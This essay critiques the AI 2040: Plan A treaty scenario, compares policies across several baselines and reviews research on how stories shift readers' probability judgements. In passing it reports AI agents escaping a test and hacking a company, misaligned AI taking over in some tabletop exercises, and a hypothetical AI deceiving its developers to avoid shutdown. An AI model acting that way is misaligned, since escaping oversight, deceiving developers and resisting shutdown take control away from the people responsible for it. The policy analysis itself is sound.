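The project's most ambitious use of the method is *AI 2040: Plan A*, led by Thomas Larsen and published in July 2026. Under Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030, the baseline date, to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says the aim is to spread the change over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

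Kokotajlo explained the 2030 baseline on a Lawfare podcast in August. That year was Larsen's median for superintelligence, though Kokotajlo expected it sooner. The team also wanted a different date from the one in *AI 2027* because they were unsure about the timing.

Both worlds have the same history until the end of the decade. AI agents improve, but companies still need human programmers in 2028. Congress passes a modest transparency law, and AI dominates that year's presidential election. The winner then has five options:

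| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races at full speed, which is the default |
| C | Slows down by a few months, while keeping its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China that each side can verify, and develops AI slowly |
| S | Shuts AI development down by international agreement |

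*AI 2040* compares several policies in one baseline. Testing Plan A against several baselines would mean asking how it performs if, for example, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 or 2045.

Plan A gets a year-by-year story up to 2040 and more than a dozen supplements, while the other plans get short scenarios. In the scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the US won't let China verify US compliance. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author admits that the short scenarios got less detail and that they "trailed off, ending ambiguously". A reader who compares Plan A with the default therefore sees a clear ending only for Plan A.

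The worlds also differ in how well America is governed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. America has to keep making good choices for about eleven years, under more than one president. A government that wise might do better than expected under Plan C too, so part of the improvement in Plan A may come from good government rather than the deal.

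The authors' rule was to assume that governments follow their main recommendations and to predict everything else. They wrote a supplement to separate the recommendations from the predictions, but Kokotajlo concedes that the line isn't always clear. In the story, for example, the United States shares its AI wealth with foreigners but gives them less than it gives its own citizens. The authors think this would happen, but they would prefer a more equal split.

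Four steps carry most of the result:

1. In 2029 both governments agree to a deal, stop new training for about six months and find nearly all the existing AI chips. The authors estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of them.
2. Companies train new models only in data centres whose research is open to the public. Data centres that serve customers keep those conversations private, and limits on the connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training.
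3. The deal lasts into the late 2030s. By the middle of that decade AI matches top human experts, and governments pause again.
4. Large numbers of these AIs, under heavy guard, help people to solve alignment by about 2040.

If the fourth step fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. If the second or third fails, the race starts again with far more chips. The team has also run about ten tabletop exercises that began with Washington and Beijing interested in such a deal. These exercises went much better on average than its others, but in roughly two of them players limited computing power without making research public. In those, alignment made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

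Kokotajlo gives Plan A about a 15 percent chance of ending in total catastrophe. He also thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in a race. If both figures measured the same outcome, he would be crediting the plan with lowering the risk by more than 35 points. But a world that adopts Plan A probably has a frightened public and unusually capable leaders, and both would help lower the risk under any plan. Unless he has allowed for this, the 15 percent is a forecast for the kind of world that adopts Plan A, and some of the difference is due to the public and the leaders rather than the plan.

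The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo's own estimate rose from 15 to 18 percent after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His estimate for Plan D fell from 30 to 20 percent, according to the Lawfare host. These are estimates of how likely governments are to choose each plan, so the change doesn't mean he thinks Plan A would work better.

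### Would governments sign it and keep it?

Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the British government, thinks the plan is politically naive. As he reads it, the authors expect China to agree because the deal would fix all its problems. He doubts that Beijing would let the public watch its regulators at work, and finds it absurd that Canada and Mongolia would host the two powers' data centres. He also says it's easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome.

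*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China would want a deal because it is losing the present race and will notice this more as American AI improves. The response also says that writing a consistent scenario is hard, since ideas the authors liked often conflicted with other parts of the story, forcing them to choose. This is a fair reply to the charge that an author can make anything happen, but it doesn't show that the resulting story is likely. The authors agree that they should have separated predictions from recommendations more clearly.

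A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the five options leave out nationalizing the AI companies. If voters are frightened of AI and angry at the companies, a candidate could promise to do this, and the reader thinks the promise would beat a complicated treaty in an election. Nationalization would change Plan A, which depends on competing companies in several countries to keep any one government from controlling the best AI.

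Kokotajlo has second thoughts about the order of events in the scenario, where almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then ask Beijing to do the same, even if this lets China catch up slightly. China would be more likely to take the offer seriously, and Washington could slow its companies down without waiting for the talks to end.

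The order matters because the treaty may come too late. In the story it begins in 2029, but at the end of July his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so on their current forecasts the treaty would start after the event it is supposed to prevent.

Cheating is another worry. The authors calculate that a secret project using the untraced 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They put its chance of success below 10 percent and conclude that cheating wouldn't be worth it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the treaty would slow America whether or not the secret project succeeded.

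### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson of Forethought makes the most detailed objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A stops an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by holding back software from around 2030, but the world keeps making chips. Davidson calculates that computing power will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapses, the postponed explosion will happen much faster.

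How much faster depends on how far research speeds up when researchers have more chips. Davidson reports that the authors expect a fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in computing power, but Kokotajlo said about threefold on the Lawfare podcast. For an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030, the two figures imply:

| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | At fivefold | At threefold |
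|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks | About six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day | Four or five days |

The shortest times are probably too short. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a fixed amount of time, however many chips researchers have. But even the longer times would leave governments little time to react.

The authors had anticipated the problem. In their plan, each country can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down, either with remote kill switches or by seizing the sites. America builds its centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds in Canada. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe. He thinks that without it, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres and start a world war.

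Plan A keeps the peace only if each side is willing to strike first when the other cheats, and Davidson doubts that either would. Nuclear deterrence requires only that each side be willing to strike back. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would lose its own in return, and its computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise America could quickly rebuild.

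Kokotajlo says that a broken deal would leave the world no worse off than if nobody had signed it, and perhaps better off, because alignment researchers would have had more time. This is true only if somebody destroys the chips. Otherwise the two governments race with far more computing power than they had in 2030, and the deal could increase the risk.

### One policy in three baselines

In Davidson's view, the harm from this failure depends on what would have happened without the treaty. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make matters much worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 percent and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the treaty could cause one by building up chips.

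Here is an invented example with three baselines for a treaty like Plan A:

| Baseline | Probability | What happens without the treaty | Points by which the treaty lowers the risk | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | AI research speeds up suddenly and governments race | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | AI improves slowly and nobody races | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | A shortage of chips prevents a sudden speed-up | −15 | −3 |
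| All three | 1.0 | | | 2 |

A pair written in baseline A would show a benefit of 10 points, five times the average. This would mislead the minister even if the author had chosen the changed variable well, given both worlds the same luck and made every actor respond sensibly. More detail or more runs in baseline A wouldn't help.

The average isn't enough either, because a treaty that lowered the risk by 2 points in every baseline would have the same average. The author should report the effect in each baseline, how likely each baseline is, and how easily the conclusion could change. In this example, the average benefit falls to zero if 8 points of probability move from A to C, making them 0.42 and 0.28. Few people could defend their probabilities for the 2030s that precisely. A minister could reasonably conclude that the treaty is a good bet only for someone fairly confident that a race is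 coming.

The table also shows the value of knowing more. If the minister could find out which baseline was true and sign only in A, the average benefit would be 0.5 × 10, or 5 points. Waiting for evidence is therefore worth up to 3 points, minus any loss from signing late. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is such evidence, because it makes baseline B less likely.

The treaty can have downsides in baseline B even if the entry for risk there is zero. Alexander writes that if AI is heading only for some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong and none of the plan really matters. One of his readers on Astral Codex Ten replied that it would matter, because slowing AI down would delay those inventions for no benefit.

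Baselines can also differ in what goes wrong. Krier worries most about governments, and fears that network taps and the power to shut down most training would help them repress people. The authors reply that the American government can already look inside data centres and take control of a company, and that publishing the research would let other people see what the government sees. A test of Plan A should include a baseline with an authoritarian president and examine whether the research would still be published.

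### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making*, a method for choosing policies when experts can't agree on the probabilities. Planners have used it on problems such as water supply, where nobody knows how the climate or the population will change. They use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. They wait until the end to ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before a different policy looked better.

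In scenario scrutiny, an author who finds that a policy makes no difference looks for a future in which it would help. Robust decision making searches for futures in which a policy does harm. An author who used only scenario scrutiny might find baseline A, where the policy helps, write a convincing story and never look for C, where it does harm.

Analysts often compare policies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available choice in the same future. Suppose the minister can also sign a version of the treaty that limits the number of new chips. This version lowers the risk by only 7 points in baseline A, because companies have less computing power for safety research, but it raises the risk by only 3 points in baseline C.

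| Choice | A | B | C | Average benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the treaty | 10 | 0 | −15 | 2 | 15 |
| Don't sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sign the version with a chip limit | 7 | 0 | −3 | 2.9 | 3 |

Signing has a better average result than not signing, but its largest regret is greater. The limited version does better on both measures. An author who had studied only baseline A wouldn't have thought of it, because the original treaty is better there.

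Davidson's alternative to Plan A resembles the limited version. He would stop the growth in computing power and let software improve slowly. He admits that this may be less safe, because large models that reason in readable text are easier to check than small ones that don't. But if it went badly, governments could allow more chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips and factories they already had. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall but leans towards starting with the one that is easier to reverse.

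Kokotajlo and Larsen have also considered what would change their recommendation. Larsen drew a diagram of the conditions in which he would favour each plan. Kokotajlo says he would move towards Plan S if he were convinced that agreements could last for decades, and towards something faster if he thought a ten-year slowdown would depend on trusting China. These conditions are close to what robust decision making is meant to produce. They would be more useful to a minister if each came with a worked scenario, even a short one, and the AI Futures Project itself says that a one-page scenario is better than none.

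AI scenarios can borrow only part of RAND's method. A computer can rerun a model of AI progress thousands of times with different settings, but nobody has a comparable model of how Beijing would react to a kill switch in Mongolia. Authors will have to write those baselines by hand, and they will miss some. The treaty's critics are a good source of baselines, since Plan A would need a new test in a world with Davidson's chip shortage, Krier's repressive government or the reader's nationalized companies.

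## How paired stories change readers' judgement

A minister who has a treaty tested in several baselines will still read some of the results as stories, and reading a story can change how likely its events seem. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, but their studies were about floods, elections and murders, so applying the results to paired AI scenarios involves some guesswork.

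### Detail and likelihood

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman split 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second group gave the higher average estimate, even though its outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen.

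Tversky and Kahneman call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. They found it with two other questions about 1983, one of which they put to 245 students:

| Event | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations (cause: the Soviet Union invades Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent (cause: a dramatic rise in prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
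| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (cause: an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another experiment, 171 students ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. When the list included the claim that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than the claim that he was a drug addict. When the list said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did, although a killing for that one reason can't be more likely than a killing for any reason. In the same way, a story in which an AI deceives its developers because it fears a shutdown will seem more likely than a statement that the AI deceives them.

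Some psychologists think people in such experiments misread the question. Someone who sees both statements might take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one statement. It then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

However, the Istanbul design can't show which group was wrong. Reading about Poland may have reminded one group of a route to a crisis that the other had overlooked, in which case the other group's estimate of 0.14 percent was too low. Similarly, Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated recent AI progress, so a vivid story that raised their estimates could have made them more accurate, even if they were responding to the detail rather than to evidence.

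### The easily imagined path

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggest why a story has this effect. People often judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine events leading to it. Kahneman and Tversky thought, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. The twenty-step story described earlier has only a 12 percent chance of coming true, but none of its steps is less than 90 percent likely. A story with two steps, one 95 percent likely and the other 50 percent, is about four times as likely to come true, yet a reader who looks for the weakest link will find the longer one more plausible.

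They also expected two biases, though they said research was lacking. The first is that people overrate futures that turn on dramatic events and underrate those that arrive through slow change. AI scenarios are full of thefts, leaked memos and close votes, and a future in which AI gradually takes over more office work would make a duller story even if it were more likely. The second is that people are too optimistic about plans, because each step of a plan seems plausible, while each of the many ways it can fail seems unlikely. This is a reason to be wary of any story about a successful treaty.

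Kahneman and Tversky also studied which event people change when they imagine a different outcome. Students read about Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager's truck hit his car at a junction. In one version he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left early and taken his usual route. The students then wrote how his family might finish a sentence beginning "If only...".

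| First change the students imagined | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| He takes another route | 33 | 8 |
| He leaves at another time | 2 | 16 |
| He drives through the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager isn't there | 13 | 18 |

When students imagined a different outcome, they mostly changed whatever had been unusual. Nobody suggested that Mr Jones might have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him. Students also tended to change the actions of the person they were thinking about. In a further version, 68 percent of those speaking for the teenager's relatives removed him from the scene, compared with 28 percent of those speaking for Mr Jones's family.

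Readers of a paired scenario may see a dramatic committee vote as the cause of whatever follows, because they can easily imagine it going the other way. Few will wonder what would have happened if computing power had grown 10 percent more slowly, though that might have mattered as much. Readers will also look for causes in what the main characters do. *Europe 2031* follows a European Commission official who can't persuade her bosses to take AI seriously, so its readers are more likely to blame Brussels than Washington. The scenario is meant to provoke that reaction, but it comes partly from the choice of heroine.

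A near miss also makes the lost alternative more painful. Kahneman and Tversky described two travellers who reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, but the other was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Of the students who answered, 96 percent said the man who missed the delayed flight would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights. The 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* is close, so readers may likewise feel more strongly about it than the evidence for its importance justifies.

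### Imagining one outcome and then the other

Simply imagining an event can make people expect it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of its season record.

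In both experiments, students who also had to explain the event made the same predictions as those who only imagined it. This is awkward for authors who hope to persuade readers by careful reasoning. Imagining the event did not change predictions of the season record, which suggests that imagination affects only some judgements.

When paired stories end differently, reading both can exaggerate the difference a reader sees between the two worlds, because imagining each outcome shifts the reader's estimate for that world. Suppose a reader initially puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent without a treaty and 20 percent with one. The story without a treaty ends in catastrophe and raises the reader's estimate for that world by 10 points, to 40 percent. The story with a treaty ends well and lowers the estimate for that world by 10 points, to 10 percent. The treaty now seems to reduce the risk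 by 30 points, three times as much as before, though the reader has learned nothing new about treaties. The shifts would cancel out only if both stories moved the reader's estimates in the same direction by the same amount.

### Getting lost in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied the effects of becoming absorbed in a story, which they call *transportation*. Most of their participants read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then rated fifteen statements about, for example, how mentally involved they were in the story and whether it affected them emotionally. The ratings gave a score between 15 and 105.

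In the first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and thought more highly of its sympathetic characters. In the second, with 69 people, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer parts of the story that seemed false. The same link between absorption and belief appeared in two larger experiments, with 274 and 258 people.

The link between absorption and belief alone could mean that people become more absorbed in stories they already agree with. The last experiment addressed this by giving readers different reading instructions. Those whose instructions made them less absorbed also held the story's beliefs less strongly. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a separate study of 152 students, reports that those who were more absorbed in a story also tended to find it more realistic. This is only a correlation, so either may cause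 the other.

Green and Brock suggest that the effect occurs because absorbed readers argue less with what they read, feel more as if the story happened to them, and come to care about its characters. They also cite earlier work in which readers of fiction accepted false statements, such as that mental illness is contagious.

Telling readers whether the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference to its effect on them. *Europe 2031* includes a statement that it isn't a prediction, and *AI 2027* has a note that its authors don't want the story to come true. The experiments didn't test these statements, and readers might treat "not a prediction" differently from "fiction". But the results give little reason to expect a disclaimer to undo a story's effect.

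These experiments also measured much simpler beliefs than a probability for 2040, and measured them soon after people read the stories. In a review of the research, Green and Appel (2024) say that stories change people "at least temporarily". The effect on a minister who reads a scenario in June may have partly faded by a vote in December.

### Experts who imagine many futures

Companies that run scenario exercises for businesses say that imagining several futures makes people less overconfident. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarizes the results in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It). Tetlock asked the experts to work through many scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards they thought every outcome was more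 likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158 percent. Their forecasts became less accurate because they had raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

Tetlock sorts experts into "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise foxes who specialized in the topic made the worst errors. Hedgehogs avoided the mistake because they dismissed strange possibilities.

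Forcing the total back to 100 percent doesn't repair the damage. Suppose an expert starts with these invented figures for Canada:

| Outcome | Before | After imagining each break-up | Scaled back to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest holds together | 15% | 35% | 22% |
| Quebec leaves and the west follows | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| The country breaks into many parts | 5% | 23% | 15% |
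| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The scaled figures are consistent, but the expert's estimate of the chance that Canada stays together has fallen by 26 percentage points because the expert spent an afternoon imagining its collapse.

Tetlock co-wrote a larger study that had a better result for scenarios, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). The experiment was part of a forecasting competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to about 45 minutes of scenario training or probability training, or to no training. Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures and use decision trees, and warned them against predicting too much change or letting their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. Probability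 training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Participants then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

People with scenario training made better forecasts than people with no training, and people with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant. The size of the gain varied, as these average first-year scores show. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible) and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

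| When and how people forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

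The two results conflict less than they seem to. The tournament's training warned people about the mistake Tetlock's experts had made, and its questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. The experts had to elaborate one story after another about a country's future. A minister reading about superintelligence in 2040 is in a position more like theirs. But reading someone else's finished story differs from both tasks, because the reader doesn't have to work out what happens next.

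Whether imagining more futures helps also depends on a person's initial estimate. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 30 percent, and two officials estimate it at 5 percent and 30 percent. If a set of vivid scenarios adds 15 percentage points to each estimate, the first official's expected score on the tournament's scale improves from about 0.55 to 0.44, while the second's worsens from 0.42 to about 0.47. The scenario consultants may be right about clients whose estimates start too low, but Tetlock's foxes probably started closer to the true chance.

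### Making readers feel it

*Europe 2031* aims to affect its readers' feelings. Its team wrote that reading about AI in the abstract is different from "feel[ing] it in your bones", and the writer Tom Chivers turned their dry scenario into a story. Co-author Daan Juijn said the aim was to engage people emotionally and "wake up the European continent", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026). Another co-author called the scenario "disciplined imagination" and hoped people would disagree with it, because that would start a real conversation about European sovereignty.

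If most officials give a serious possibility no thought, there is a good case for using a story to make them consider it. Tversky and Kahneman object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on how likely it is. The computing researchers reviewed by Barnett and colleagues mostly had purposes other than estimating probabilities, such as provoking ethical reflection, finding risks early and learning what people want from a technology.

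But a scenario's author also chooses which danger readers feel. The *Europe 2031* team thinks there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, perhaps even causing human extinction. They deliberately wrote almost entirely about European sovereignty instead, because they think Europe needs power before it can reduce any other risk. If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, 18,000 words about European decline may leave readers more worried about decline than about extinction, whatever the introduction says.

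*AI 2027* drew the opposite complaint, that it made readers feel helpless. In Reboot's podcast conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, argues that the smooth narrative makes events look inevitable and makes it hard to tell which claims rest on which research. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing. Huang thinks forecasts by prominent people shape what happens, so such forecasts should show readers where they could intervene.

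Huang also objects to drawing a single line on a graph while admitting that the error bars would fill the whole plot. She argues that readers will remember the line. Kahneman and Tversky's work suggests she is right. An author can fairly reply that a story needs some date, but readers will still anchor on it.

Jessica's complaint about the two endings applies to any pair. One ends in extinction and the other in people settling the solar system, which she says reduces the future to extremes. She compares paired endings to her school debates. One team would argue that failing to pass a law would kill everyone, the other that passing it would, and both had research to support every step of the argument. Readers who see only a terrible ending and a wonderful one are in much the same position as the judges of such a debate, because they learn which side to support but not how much the choice matters.

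Kokotajlo told Huang that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to influence events that much. He thought recommendations would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading, and he preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence privately. Huang thinks he underrates his influence and should have waited until the recommendations were ready. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the team's full alternative, came out 15 months after *AI 2027*.

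The conversation also gives reasons to doubt how persuasive such stories are. Jessica found *AI 2027*'s novelistic style hard to keep reading, and Huang thought the ending was too much like science fiction to convince anyone who wasn't already half persuaded. This fits Green and Brock's results, since readers who don't become absorbed in a story argue with it more. The effect may be strongest in readers who enjoy the story.

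### Who read them

It is easier to show that important people read these scenarios than that the scenarios changed their minds. Vice President Vance appears to have referred to *AI 2027*, which suggests that it reached the White House. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* mocks *Europe 2031* but reports that members of the European Parliament had read it. It also cites The Guardian, which wrote that the story had fed "a feverish discussion" about European technological independence during G7 talks.

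European officials were talking about both *Europe 2031* and data centres, but that attention is weak evidence that the story influenced policy. The European Commission had proposed a law intended to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years a week before the story appeared on 11 June 2026. The story may have added urgency to a debate that was already under way. Juijn called the plan "too little, too late", and if the EU later goes further, it will be hard to say whether the story contributed.

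Researchers could measure the effect on readers more directly. They could randomly assign people to read the race ending of *AI 2027*, the slowdown ending, both or neither, then ask everyone to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe after each of the committee's possible votes. Comparing the groups would show whether reading both endings widens the gap between the two estimates, as in the treaty example. Asking again after three months would show whether any change lasts.

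### What authors can do about it

The simplest precaution is to ask readers for their estimates before they start. In Tetlock's exercise, nobody would have known that the experts' probabilities had drifted without the earlier figures. A reader whose estimate of a treaty's value rises from 10 points to 30 can then look for an argument that justifies the change. If the estimate rose only because the second story was very sad, it should go back down.

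Asking before reading doesn't by itself prevent the drift, but the way an author asks can help. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a question about a health survey of men. Many put the share who were over 55 and had had a heart attack above the share who had had a heart attack, which is impossible. Small changes to the question prevented most of these errors:

| How the question was put | Students who made the error |
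|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| As a number of men out of 100 | 25% |
| As a number out of 100, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A scenario writer could copy the last version of the health survey by asking readers to imagine 100 worlds that start like this one. Readers would say in how many of them governments sign the treaty, then in how many they sign it and avoid a catastrophe. The second number can't be larger than the first. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like it, so the story in which they adopt it and all goes well can't be more than 20 percent likely. A reader who finishes the story feeling that it will probably happen has overlooked the low chance of adoption. The health survey was a much easier problem, though, and the change in wording may help less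 after a long story.

Offering money seems to improve judgement less than changing the wording does. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they chose turned up in rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra colour at the front, so it could never be the better bet. Sixty-five percent of those playing for real money chose it, as did 62 percent of those only imagining the bet. Knowledge of statistics helps when people can see two statements side by side, but in one well-known problem experts and novices gave similar answers when each person saw only one. Most readers of a scenario also see only one version, without a less detailed account of the same future to compare it with.

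Giving both worlds the same length and vividness helps keep the comparison fair. Green and Brock's last experiment implies that readers will believe the story they get lost in, so if the baseline story is moving and its counterpart is dry, the comparison will be biased before anyone considers the policy. *Europe 2031* biases it towards decline, and *AI 2040* biases it towards its own plan. Authors could test for this by asking a few readers to rate both stories on Green and Brock's scale. If one scores 80 and the other 50, they could cut scenes from the first or give the second a character readers care about.

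Two stories of the same length can look equally likely, even if the author thinks one has a 60 percent chance and the other 5 percent. The author should print those figures beside the stories, but readers should make their own estimates before seeing the figures, so that they don't adopt the author's.

A third world breaks up the contrast between heaven and hell that Huang complained about. But Tetlock's findings on experts suggest that each added world may also raise the total probability that readers assign. The tournament's scenario training taught people to check that their probabilities added up to 100 percent, and those people forecast somewhat better. Readers of three worlds should therefore divide 100 points among the three and a fourth option, "something else". The third world should probably be undramatic, since people tend to underrate slow change. For a treaty pair, the third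 world might be one where the treaty helps slightly and AI improves more slowly than anyone expected.

Authors can also mark the few steps their argument depends on. Absorbed readers notice fewer false notes, so they can't be relied on to find the weak steps themselves. Tversky and Kahneman's die problem suggests that pointing out the key step can help. They showed 88 other students two arguments, a correct one based on the longer sequence containing the shorter, and a mistaken one for choosing the longer sequence. Of these students, 76 percent picked the correct argument. The same approach was much less effective in a problem about a woman's personality, where the intuitive answer was stronger, and a scenario's characters may affect readers' intuitions in a similar way.

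In *Europe 2031*, one such step is the assumption that the AI race has clear winners whom others must depend on. If power over AI ends up spread among many countries and companies, Europe might do better by specializing than by spending enormous sums to catch up. A margin note there would show readers where to disagree, but it would also interrupt the story, and they would probably feel it less. An author who wants both effects could tell the story without notes, then add a page listing the steps, the evidence for each and what would happen if each one failed.
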